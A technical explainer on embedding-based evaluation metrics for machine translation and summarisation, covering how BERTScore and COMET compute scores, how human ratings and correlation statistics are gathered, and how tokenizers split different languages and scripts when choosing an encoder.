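# Embedding-based evaluation metrics across languages and writing scripts, and how to choose an encoder for a target language

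## How embedding-based metrics turn two texts into a score

Embedding-based evaluation metrics grade machine-generated text, such as a translation or a summary, by comparing it with another text, usually a reference that a person wrote for the same input. A language model turns both texts into lists of numbers, and the metric measures how close the two lists are. Developers use the score to choose between two systems or check whether another round of training helped, since human judges are slow, expensive and, for many languages, hard to find.

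Embedding-based metrics use the same arithmetic for every language, but the quality of the embeddings varies because encoders are trained on far more text in some languages and scripts than in others. A metric that closely tracks human opinion in English can therefore mislead in Hausa, or in Hindi typed in Latin letters. Seeing where this happens requires some familiarity with the steps between text and score, which are easiest to introduce through older metrics that don't use a language model.

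Surface metrics count the words or characters that two texts share. BLEU, for many years the standard in machine translation, counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, usually with n from one to four. As summarized in *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), BLEU calculates, for each n, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, pooling the counts over the whole test set. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and, if the output is too short, multiplies the result by a penalty factor below 1. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. Its extension, chrF++, also compares pairs of adjacent words.

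Counting of this kind misses paraphrase. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". The second sentence means the same as the reference but shares only one word with it. Surface metrics are still used, partly because they don't need a model that knows the language. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), used chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai because its model-based metrics agreed so little with one another on those languages. For Bhojpuri, the correlation between one pair of those metrics was −0.008.

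### From text to vectors

An embedding-based metric first uses a tokenizer to split each text into tokens, the pieces that the model takes as input. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The tokenizer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, keeps common words whole and splits other words into shorter character sequences from its vocabulary.

An encoder, which is a pretrained language model, then assigns each token an embedding, a vector (list of numbers). In roberta-large, a widely used English encoder, each vector has 1,024 entries. BERT and similar encoders learned to produce embeddings by predicting hidden words in large collections of text. Each layer of an encoder updates a token's vector using the vectors around it, so "bank" gets a different embedding next to "river" than next to "loan".

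The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and −1 for opposite vectors.

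### BERTScore step by step

BERTScore is a token-matching metric: it pairs similar tokens in two texts and averages their similarities. Call the reference x, with k tokens, and the candidate (the text under evaluation) y, with m tokens. The encoder processes each text separately and returns one embedding per token. The program then computes the cosine of every reference token with every candidate token, which fills a grid of k rows and m columns. Three scores come out of the grid:

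Recall: R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision: P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is calculated by finding each reference token's similarity to its closest match in the candidate, then averaging these values. Low recall means that something in the reference has no counterpart in the candidate. Precision is calculated the same way but starts from the candidate tokens, so it drops when the candidate contains material with no counterpart in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

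Suppose the reference is "cold rain", the candidate is "chilly rainy weather", and each word is one token. The similarities here are invented for illustration.

| | chilly | rainy | weather | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cold** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **rain** | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Best in column** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |

Recall is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.80. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.85/1.65, about 0.824. The surplus word "weather" lowers precision but does not affect recall. The matching is greedy, meaning that a token can be the best match more than once. Here, "rain" is the best match for both "rainy" and "weather". MoverScore, a metric from the same year, solves an optimal-transport problem instead of matching greedily. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore did as well as MoverScore or better once they added MoverScore's other refinements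 to it.

An optional weighting gives rare tokens more influence. Each token's weight is its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If "rain" had twice the weight of "cold" in the example, recall would be (0.9 + 2 × 0.8)/3, or about 0.83. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so the package can also rescale them to spread them out, without changing how they rank systems.

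The choice among the three scores can matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for translation, where it was the most reliable. They also tested image captions from twelve systems, comparing each system's BERTScore with the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as a human's. Recall correlated with that share at 0.888 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none), F1 at only 0.322, and precision at −0.105.

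They also tested word order, using pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words but differ in meaning. They measured the chance that a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. BLEU reached 0.527 and BERTScore's F1 reached 0.685. Contextual embeddings clearly carry some information about order, but a metric that gets almost a third of these comparisons wrong can't reliably detect swapped words.

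### The encoder behind the score

The formulas don't specify which encoder supplies the embeddings, so the bert-score package sets a default for each language. According to its PyPI page, *BERTScore*, the package uses roberta-large for English, a Chinese BERT for Chinese and a Turkish BERT for Turkish, with SciBERT as a separate option for English scientific text. For all other languages, it uses multilingual BERT, a single encoder for 104 languages. Zhang and colleagues call multilingual BERT suitable for languages other than English, but warn that its scores are less stable for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few human ratings to learn from.

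A user can override the default by naming one of about 130 supported encoders or loading another from a file. In the version that Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BERT Score* describes, the user supplies either a two-letter language code or the name of an encoder. The package doesn't check that the text is in a matching language. Someone who names roberta-large and passes in Hindi or Hausa gets a precision, a recall and an F1 that look just like the scores for English. This can easily happen by accident when someone copies a command from an English project without changing the language code.

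The package's PyPI page recommends replacing roberta-large with deberta-xlarge-mnli, which correlates better with human scores. That evidence comes from translations into English, and deberta-xlarge-mnli is an English encoder, so the recommendation doesn't apply to output in Tamil or Amharic.

The BERTScore package prints a short code that identifies the encoder, the layer the embeddings came from, and the software version. A score reported without that code is hard to compare with any other. The common encoders accept at most 510 tokens of text, and the package drops the rest without warning. Because the limit is in tokens rather than words, a document that fits in one language may be cut off when translated into another.

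### One vector for a whole text

A simpler design gives each text a single embedding and computes the cosine similarity between the two. Some encoders, such as LaBSE and LASER, were trained to place sentences with the same meaning close together, even across languages. They can compare an output directly with its source in another language, without a reference. With an ordinary encoder, the common shortcut is average pooling, which takes the mean of all the token embeddings in the text.

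Pooling loses detail about how individual tokens match. If every token embedding has length 1, the dot product of the two pooled vectors equals the average of the entire similarity grid, including poor matches. For "cold rain" and "chilly rainy weather", that average is 3.9/6, or 0.65. The cosine then divides this by the lengths of the pooled vectors, which depend on how similar the tokens within each text are. BERTScore keeps only the best match for each token and can show which token had no good match. It also separates omissions from additions, which a single cosine can't do because it is the same in both directions. A wrong number in a long sentence changes either score only slightly, but a person can find it in the token grid.

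### Trained metrics

Unlike BERTScore and whole-text cosine, trained metrics learn from human ratings. Developers further train an encoder on outputs that people have graded, so that it learns to predict the grade. The best-known family of these metrics is *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), which takes the source, the machine's output and a reference as input.

COMET passes each text separately through XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. It combines the encoder's layers using weights learned in training, then averages the token embeddings into one vector per text: s for the source, h for the output, and r for the reference. It then joins six vectors into one: h, r, the entry-by-entry products of h with s and of h with r, and the absolute differences between h and s and between h and r. A small neural network, the regressor, converts the combined vector into a score. Training adjusts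 the regressor and the encoder together to reduce the squared difference between that score and the human rating. COMET doesn't include s by itself because, in a trial, adding it raised agreement with human judgments in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those 8.

Rei and colleagues also built a ranking version with no regressor. Each training example contains a better and a worse translation of the same source, and training moves the better translation's embedding closer to those of the source and reference than the worse translation's embedding is. At test time, the score depends on the distances between the output's embedding and those of the source and reference.

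The ranking version agreed with human judgments better than BLEU, chrF and BERTScore on translations from English into seven of eight languages, the exception being Russian. The two versions with a regressor had more mixed results, although the paper's summary puts all three COMET models ahead "across the board". For Gujarati they reached 0.552 and 0.564, while BERTScore with the same encoder and no training on ratings reached 0.584. Both also scored slightly below BERTScore for Kazakh. Their training data included neither language and covered mostly European ones. How well a trained metric works for a language thus depends on both the text its encoder learned from and the ratings it was later trained on.

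The version in common use today, COMET-22, uses a larger XLM-RoBERTa and was trained mainly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025). A related metric, COMETKiwi, works without a reference. Some newer trained metrics start from a large language model. MetricX-25, for example, builds on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Researchers also prompt general-purpose models for a grade without training them for the task. These prompted models are not embedding-based metrics, but they are now evaluated alongside them in the same tests.

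### How people rate the outputs

Researchers judge a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, which they collect in several ways. In direct assessment, a rater gives each translation a number from 0 to 100. Any competent bilingual can do it, but the scores are noisy. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark every error and assign it a category and a severity. A formula then subtracts points, usually 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, estimate that MQM can cost about ten times as much per segment (the sentence or passage being rated), and point out that some low-resource languages have no such experts. The formula also ignores length, so printing a passage twice doubles its penalty.

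Their own protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), sits between MQM and direct assessment. Raters mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then give a score from 0 to 100 with those markings in view. They tested it on 13 English–German translations of the same material, one of them human. ESA ranked 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as WMT's expert MQM ratings. A new round of MQM matched the same share, and direct assessment matched markedly fewer.

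The raters matter as much as the protocol. In that study, the new MQM round found 0.53 errors per segment, where WMT's MQM experts had found 3.37 in the same translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap between WMT's ESA annotations and those of highly skilled translators following a more exacting protocol. The translators caught 90% of the errors in the ESA annotations, which contained only 21% of the errors the translators found. A metric's measured agreement with human judgment therefore depends on who the raters were and what instructions they followed.

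The newest protocol shows raters several translations at once to reduce the noise. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English–Japanese output with one to four versions on the screen. Three versions worked best. Average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17, which is still wide on a 100-point scale. WMT (2026) has since adopted contrastive ESA as its standard for judging metrics.

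### Measuring agreement

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares the usual measures of how well metric scores match human scores for the same outputs. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. It takes the size of differences into account, but one extreme point can dominate it. In the paper's example, adding a single outlier raised Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while a rank-based measure was 0.82. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it measures how well the metric's ordering of outputs matches the human ordering, even when the relationship between the scores is curved.

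Kendall's τ measures how consistently a metric and a human put pairs of outputs in the same order. If they agree on C pairs and disagree on D, the basic version of τ is (C − D) divided by the total number of pairs, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Pairwise accuracy is easier to read because it is the share of pairs that the metric orders as the human does.

Ties between human scores make it harder to evaluate metrics. Modern systems produce many flawless translations, and in one English–German test set 53% of the pairs had equal MQM scores. If a rater scores six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, a metric that gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. A metric that gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 assigns different scores to six pairs that the rater scored equally. A common variant of Kendall's τ rates the two metrics almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues count a correctly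 predicted tie as a success, so their version of pairwise accuracy gives the metrics 0.93 and 0.60. Because metrics like COMET almost never give two outputs exactly the same score, they also count differences below a set threshold as ties.

### Ranking systems and ranking single outputs

All of these statistics apply at two levels. For system-level agreement, researchers average each system's scores over the test set and compare the metric's ranking of the systems with the human ranking. Segment-level agreement concerns single sentences or passages. WMT currently computes it among translations of the same source segment. If translations of different segments were pooled, a metric could agree better with human scores merely because its scores tracked how hard each source is to translate.

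A metric can agree with human judgments more closely on whole systems than on single sentences, because averaging cancels random errors. A metric that often scores single sentences too high or too low can still rank systems well when its scores are averaged over a few hundred sentences. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for one system's style. In the English-to-Finnish results of Zhang and colleagues, BLEU and BERTScore had similar Pearson correlations over whole systems (0.962 and 0.972), but on single sentences Kendall's τ was 0.355 for BLEU and 0.546 for BERTScore. From Turkish into English, BERTScore agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did on single sentences (0.292 against 0.145) but less well over systems (0.499 against 0.657).

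Another possible cause is that the Turkish comparison had only five systems. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses fairly typical WMT data, with 12 to 26 systems and 557 to 1,976 segments per language pair. With so few systems, one misplaced system can change the result substantially, and with even fewer, the statistic barely discriminates. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, reports a perfect system-level Kendall correlation of 1.00 for BLEU, BERTScore, LaBSE and COMET, and takes this as a sign of reliability. But a ranking of three systems can only produce 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and every figure the study gives for a single task is one of these, so the perfect scores give little evidence about which metric is better.

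WMT's 2025 comparison had around 20 systems per language pair, and the metrics that ranked systems best still differed from those that scored single segments best. Averaged over 14 language pairs, a plain prompt to GPT-4.1 shared first place at ranking systems but fell in the 18th rank group on single segments. Lavie and colleagues found that YiSi-1 (a token-matching metric similar to BERTScore), chrF and BERTScore took the top segment-level places, ahead of COMET-22, which was trained on human ratings. They could not fully explain this result. Their test had harder and longer source texts than in earlier years, fewer segments for each language, and a wider range of languages.

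## How tokenizers split different languages and scripts

Every embedding-based metric splits text into tokens before computing embeddings, so the tokenizer affects the score. The tokenizer of roberta-large, BERTScore's default encoder for English, keeps most English words whole but breaks the average Nepali word into about eleven pieces. A typical piece is smaller than one letter.

### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

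Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method, starts from single characters or bytes. It counts every adjacent pair in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. For example, if the corpus contains "the" ten times, "hat" five times and "that" three times, BPE first merges "t" and "h", which appear together 13 times. It then merges "th" and "e" into "the", followed by "at", "hat" and "that". If the vocabulary has room for only three merges, "that" stays split into "th" and "at".

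WordPiece, which BERT and multilingual BERT use, also builds larger pieces from smaller ones, favoring pairs that occur together more often than the frequencies of their parts would predict. A third method, Unigram, starts with a large set of candidate pieces and removes the least useful ones. The SentencePiece library implements both BPE and Unigram. It treats spaces as ordinary characters, so the text doesn't need to be split into words first. XLM-RoBERTa uses a SentencePiece tokenizer.

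All of these methods fill the vocabulary mainly with frequent strings. If the corpus is mostly English, most entries are English words and endings, and Tamil or Amharic is covered by short pieces at best. Multilingual encoders share one vocabulary among all their languages. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) gives the size of multilingual BERT's vocabulary as 119,547 tokens. An even split among its 104 languages would leave about 1,150 for each. Google oversampled the smaller Wikipedias when building the vocabulary, but low-resource languages remain underrepresented.

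Balancing the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that tokenizers trained the same way still compress some languages better than others, largely because of how the tokenizer's design interacts with features of the language. Training on parallel text made little difference, but letting tokens span spaces narrowed the gaps substantially.

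### Fertility and parity

Fertility is the usual measure of how finely a tokenizer splits a language:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

Parity compares two languages on the same content. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, give the formula for the premium of language A over language B:

premium = |T(s_A)| / |T(s_B)|

Here s_A and s_B are the same sentences in languages A and B, and |T(s)| is the number of tokens that tokenizer T produces for s. If B is English, a premium of 1 means that both versions take the same number of tokens, and a premium of 3 means that the translation takes three times as many. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work that found up to 15-fold differences between languages.

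Fertility, the number of tokens per word, depends on what counts as a word. Software usually counts the strings between spaces, which doesn't work for Thai, Khmer, Chinese or Japanese because they don't put spaces between words. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022), XLM-RoBERTa appears to need 31 tokens per Japanese "word". For these languages, tokens per 100 characters is a better measure.

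An average also doesn't show how the splits are distributed across words. A tokenizer that cuts each of ten words in two has a fertility of 2, and so does one that keeps nine whole and cuts the tenth into eleven pieces. Rust and colleagues therefore also report the share of words that a tokenizer splits at all, and *Beyond Fertility* (2025) proposes measuring how many words stay whole.

### Unknown tokens, characters and bytes

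Tokenizers differ in how they handle a word that isn't in the vocabulary and that common pieces don't cover. WordPiece replaces the entire word with a single unknown-token symbol if it can't build the word from its pieces, which discards the spelling. XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary contains the individual characters of nearly every script in its training data, so it can spell the word one character at a time.

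Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 and RoBERTa use, starts from the 256 possible byte values, so it never needs an unknown-token symbol. However, it can make sequences longer, because a single character can take several bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, while a Devanagari letter or vowel sign takes three. The English word "Nepali" and its Devanagari equivalent, नेपाली (*nepālī*), both have six characters, but the first takes six bytes and the second takes 18.

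Blevins and Zettlemoyer used Wikipedia text to measure fertility (tokens per word) and the percentage of tokens that were the unknown symbol. Each cell gives the two values in that order.

| | BERT (English) | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 1.38 (0.03%) | 1.37 (0.22%) | 1.42 (0.001%) |
| **Russian** | 3.05 (0.02%) | 1.92 (0.53%) | 1.82 (0.002%) |
| **Arabic** | 2.91 (0.60%) | 1.95 (0.05%) | 1.73 (0.001%) |
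| **Hindi** | 1.98 (12.06%) | 1.64 (0.05%) | 1.39 (0.001%) |
| **Korean** | 1.60 (59.65%) | 2.65 (0.25%) | 2.53 (0.03%) |

The English BERT has the lowest fertility on Korean, at 1.60 tokens per word, only because it turns many whole words into one unknown token each. Fertility alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a Korean encoder. XLM-RoBERTa splits Hindi slightly less than English, so a non-Latin script doesn't always mean heavy splitting.

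Multilingual BERT does well on every language in this table, but the table includes only scripts that were in its training data. In *UNKs Everywhere*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) built a separate vocabulary for each of 21 languages and checked which entries multilingual BERT could assemble from its own pieces. It failed on 2% of the Hindi entries, 75% of the Sinhala, 79% of the Khmer and 86% of the Amharic. These are shares of a vocabulary, not of running text, but the Amharic figure is so high that most Amharic sentences will consist largely of unknown tokens. The bert-score package still uses multilingual BERT for Amharic unless the user names another encoder.

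In the same study, the share of unknown entries correlated at −0.798 with how well multilingual BERT recognized names of people, places and organizations. The five languages with the most unknown entries are written in scripts absent from the encoder's training data, which probably explains part of the correlation. A better tokenizer alone would not have made up for the lack of Amharic training text, for example.

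### A pattern that cuts words at vowel signs

Byte-level tokenizers have a further weakness in many South and Southeast Asian scripts. Before BPE runs, a search pattern splits the text into chunks, and merges can't cross chunk boundaries. GPT-2's pattern treats a word as a run of Unicode letters. Devanagari is an abugida, a script in which each consonant has a built-in vowel and attached marks indicate other vowels. Unicode doesn't class these marks as letters, so the pattern splits the word at every mark.

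In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) show that the letters-only pattern splits नेपाली into six chunks, while a pattern that accepts marks keeps it as one. The same patterns split the sentence म नेपाली बोल्छु ("I speak Nepali") as follows, with each character transcribed in Latin script. The virama is a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel.

| Pattern | Chunks | Count |
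|---|---|---|
| Letters only | ma · na · e · pa · ā · la · ī · ba · o · la · virama · cha · u | 13 |
| Letters and marks | ma · nepālī · bolchu | 3 |

BPE merges only within a chunk, so a text cannot have fewer tokens than chunks, however large the vocabulary or training corpus. For Nepali, Regmi and colleagues calculate a minimum of 4.67 tokens per word with the letters-only pattern and 1.14 with the corrected one. They then trained two tokenizers that differed only in this pattern, which produced 4.78 and 1.58 tokens per word. Adding Nepali training text, the obvious remedy for a low-resource language, made little difference under the letters-only pattern. Raising the Nepali share from 5% to 95% changed fertility by 1.7%, compared with 33.9% under the corrected pattern.

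The letters-only pattern split text into more chunks in all 17 abugidas tested, with 1.47 times as many in Tibetan and 9.02 times as many in Thai. It made no difference in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese script. Everyday Arabic is nearly unaffected because writers leave out most vowel marks, but a sample of fully vocalized Arabic, the kind found in scripture and language textbooks, broke into 6.5 times as many chunks.

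Among encoders, the flaw mainly affects RoBERTa and its relatives that reuse GPT-2's tokenizer. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa don't use the pattern. On a set of translated sentences, GPT-2's tokenizer produced 10.97 tokens per Nepali word and 1.28 per English word, while that of IndicBERTv2, an encoder for Indian languages, produced 1.58 per Nepali word and 1.24 per English word. Blevins and Zettlemoyer report a much lower figure for RoBERTa on Hindi, 2.84 tokens per word. This is probably an undercount, because Regmi and colleagues calculate a minimum of 3.30 for Hindi.

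### What the splits do to the score

Unknown tokens can make a bad output look perfect. Suppose an Amharic reference and a wrong translation each consist of five words that multilingual BERT can't build from its vocabulary. The encoder receives five unknown-token symbols for each sentence and returns the same embeddings, so BERTScore is exactly 1. If the sentences also contain known words, the context makes the embeddings of two unknown words differ, but both start from the same vector and still tend to match.

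BLEU can have a similar problem when it runs on text that already contains unknown-token symbols. *CoTK* (2020), a toolkit for evaluating generated text, therefore never counts an n-gram with an unknown token as a match, but BERTScore's formulas have no such rule.

The unknown-token symbol can also be useful. *Mismatching-Aware Unsupervised Translation Quality Estimation For Low-Resource Languages* (2022) describes a token-matching metric that uses XLM-RoBERTa to compare a translation directly with its source. Without a safeguard, a system that copied the source would get the top score of 1. To stop copied words from matching the source, the metric replaces each output word with the unknown-token symbol unless the word is on a list of common words in the target language.

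Splitting a word into characters or bytes keeps its spelling but gives it extra weight. A word in six pieces counts six times in BERTScore's average. For example, a two-word reference might contain a common word in one piece, whose best match is 0.9, and a name in six pieces, whose best matches average 0.5. Recall is then (0.9 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or about 0.56, but it would be 0.70 if each word counted once. Average pooling also weights words by their number of pieces, so COMET's text embeddings have the same problem. Weighting by inverse document frequency can overcorrect, because a piece that occurs in every reference gets a weight of zero, and a word made entirely of such pieces doesn't count towards the score.

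Short pieces also match by chance. In UTF-8, every Devanagari character begins with the byte E0, followed by either A4 or A5. Two unrelated Hindi words therefore share many of their bytes, and an encoder can tell identical fragments apart only if it has learned to use their context. In comparisons between languages, short pieces can instead fail to match. *A new approach to calculating BERTScore for automatic assessment of translation quality* (2022) gives an example in which multilingual BERT cuts Russian words into pieces too small to match anything in the English sentence.

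Heavy splitting reduces how many words fit within the encoder's limit of 510 tokens. The limit allows about 398 words of English at 1.28 tokens per word, but only 46 words of Nepali at 10.97 tokens per word. BERTScore with roberta-large would therefore ignore more than half of a 100-word Nepali summary.

### Marks that disappear before the encoder

Some tokenizers delete information without leaving any symbol to mark the loss. For example, BERT's lowercase setting also strips accents. This does little harm in English, but it also removes several Devanagari vowel signs, which Unicode puts in the same class as accents. The Hindi words में ("in") and मैं ("I") both become म, and a metric would treat them as the same word. The cased version of multilingual BERT, which the bert-score package uses, keeps these marks.

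*NEPSEE* (2026), a Nepali sentiment benchmark, found this kind of loss in three BERT models made for Nepali. Their default tokenizers deleted about 44.5% of combining marks, and only 35% to 37% of words reached the encoder intact. The deletions also raised fertility from 1.20–1.27 to 1.95–2.04 because the damaged words no longer matched entries in the vocabulary.

Restoring the marks raised macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the sentiment classes, by 0.084 and 0.049 for two of the models and lowered it by 0.095 for the third. A test on hidden tokens suggests that the effect depends on how each model was pretrained. The model that gained most guessed 51.8% of hidden tokens correctly with the marks and 20.5% without them, so its developers had evidently trained it on text with marks. For all three models, the test correctly predicted whether restoring the marks would help. An encoder works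 best with the settings its developers used in pretraining, even when those settings damage the text.

These results come from sentiment classification. They show that a tokenizer's settings can change an encoder's performance considerably, but they do not measure how much a metric's agreement with human ratings would fall.

### Fertility as a way to choose a model

Fertility is a useful guide to choosing an encoder, but not a sufficient one. Rust and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with single-language BERT models in nine languages. Multilingual BERT split words much more than the single-language models did in Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Turkish and Russian, and its results on language tasks lagged furthest behind in the first four. The single-language models for those four had also been trained on more text in their language. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained new models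 on equal data with each kind of tokenizer, and found that a dedicated tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of pretraining data.

However, a dedicated tokenizer changes which pieces the model learns from as well as how many there are, and the number alone is a weak guide. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) tested this on Nepali in Latin letters in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*. They fine-tuned three small text generators on 9,000 examples, three times each, and compared the outputs with 1,000 references. Bits per byte, in the last column, measures how improbable the reference text is under a model, so lower is better.

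| Model | Tokens per word | chrF++ | BERTScore F1 | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.72 | 29.02 | 0.750 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.94 | 30.51 | 0.755 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.00 | 30.61 | 0.757 | 0.821 |

Gemma had the lowest fertility and did worst on every measure. The BERTScore results deserve little weight because they rely on multilingual BERT, which nobody had validated for Romanized Nepali, but Gemma also came last on the other measures.

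The three models differ in much more than their tokenizers. Gemma is the smallest, and its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens, compared with up to 9 trillion for Llama and 18 trillion for Qwen. Its large vocabulary keeps fertility low but takes up 22.6% of its parameters, leaving fewer for the rest of the model. The gap in fertility is also small, at about 10% between the lowest and the highest. Spelling conventions mattered just as much. On a separate sample of Nepali sentences, converting a case-sensitive romanization to lowercase cut fertility by 13% to 14%. Pant and colleagues therefore call their result a counterexample to choosing models by fertility, not an estimate of fertility's effect.

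The study supports an even narrower conclusion about encoders, because it evaluated text generators on what they wrote after fine-tuning, whereas a metric uses an encoder to compare existing texts. It is a good reason not to prefer one encoder over another because of a 10% difference in fertility, but it is not evidence that eleven tokens per word, or a sentence full of unknown tokens, is harmless.

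Controlled experiments with text generators gave similar results. Ali and colleagues trained 24 models that differed only in their tokenizers and found that neither fertility nor parity always predicted accuracy. A clearly unsuitable tokenizer did lower accuracy, however. Across five European languages, a model with GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 39.4%, compared with 41.4% for the model with the best multilingual tokenizer. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes BPE so that each merge helps whichever language the tokenizer currently compresses worst. This made token counts more even across languages, but for nearly all of 22 languages the change in accuracy was within the standard error.

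Both studies measured accuracy on language tasks, not how well a metric's scores follow human ratings. Fertility and the rate of unknown tokens can rule out an encoder for a language, but choosing among the remaining encoders requires comparing the metric scores each one produces with human ratings.

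## What English-only encoders can do in other languages

A tokenizer determines which pieces of a text reach the encoder, but how useful their embeddings are depends on what the encoder learned in pretraining. Encoders labelled English-only, such as roberta-large, do surprisingly well in some other languages. Some text in other languages remains in their training data, many languages share names, numbers, loanwords and word pieces with English, and some of the structure that a model learns from English applies to other languages too. These factors help much more in Spanish than in Swahili. A metric can also benefit from shared spelling even when the encoder has not learned what the words mean.

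### Foreign text in English training data

Blevins and Zettlemoyer proposed the contamination explanation in 2022. Earlier papers had reported that English models worked well in languages they had supposedly never encountered. One research group had noticed foreign text in its corpora but assumed there was too little to matter. To measure how much there was, Blevins and Zettlemoyer ran a language classifier over every line of five corpora used to train English models, and over the first 50 million documents of a sixth. They kept the lines that the classifier labeled as non-English with a confidence above 0.6.

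By this estimate, RoBERTa's training data contained 222 million non-English tokens, or 0.78% of the total. BERT's smaller training set contained 1.3 million. Web crawls had the most non-English text. C4, a large web corpus, still contained about 406 million non-English tokens after its developers used a classifier to exclude other languages.

The amount of non-English text varied enormously by language. RoBERTa's data included 40.3 million tokens of Spanish and 37.8 million of German, but only 1.6 million of Hindi and 48,500 of Swahili. The number of speakers doesn't predict these amounts well. Albanian had the most text of any non-English language, with 42.5 million tokens, nearly all from one collection of news articles.

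Because language classifiers make mistakes, Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most contained only non-English text. Some mixed it with English or included a translation, such as a Japanese word followed by "college". In a corpus of stories, about a quarter of the flagged lines were entirely in English, so small counts such as the one for Swahili could be quite inaccurate.

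### How English encoders performed

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested English and multilingual models across more than 50 languages. In the first test, the models predicted hidden words in Wikipedia articles. The results are in bits per character, and lower values are better. If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, that prediction adds −log₂ p bits to the total, so a probability of 1/8 adds three bits. Dividing the total by the number of characters makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The table uses the large versions of RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa and the base version of BERT.

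| | BERT (English) | RoBERTa (English) | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 1.285 | 0.516 | 0.938 | 1.131 |
| **Spanish** | 3.281 | 1.345 | 1.036 | 1.165 |
| **German** | 3.430 | 1.634 | 1.102 | 1.218 |
| **Greek** | 6.934 | 3.885 | 1.793 | 1.440 |
| **Arabic** | 6.214 | 3.899 | 1.849 | 1.691 |
| **Hindi** | 4.240* | 1.407 | 1.876 | 1.516 |

RoBERTa comes fairly close to the multilingual encoders in Spanish and German, but needs more than twice as many bits as XLM-RoBERTa in Greek and Arabic. BERT, which was trained on far less non-English text, does much worse in all four languages.

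The star on BERT's Hindi value means that more than 10% of the Hindi tokens are the unknown-token symbol. BERT can predict that symbol without knowing which word it replaced, so the value makes Hindi look easier than it is. The distortion is worse in Korean, where BERT scores 0.781 bits per character, better than it does in English.

RoBERTa's Hindi value has no star because its tokenizer works on bytes. At 1.407, it is the best Hindi value in the table, even though RoBERTa is an English encoder. Blevins and Zettlemoyer don't discuss this result, but the tokenizer is a likely cause. Devanagari characters differ mainly in the last of their three bytes, so the first two are easy to predict. Dividing by the number of characters corrects for the larger number of predictions but not for the clues that small pieces provide. For example, the number of hidden pieces shows roughly how long the hidden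 word is.

Thai shows the same pattern as Hindi. They are the only languages other than English in which RoBERTa beat multilingual BERT on this test, and RoBERTa's tokenizer splits both scripts at their vowel signs. A low value here can therefore reflect knowledge of spelling, specifically of which bytes tend to follow one another.

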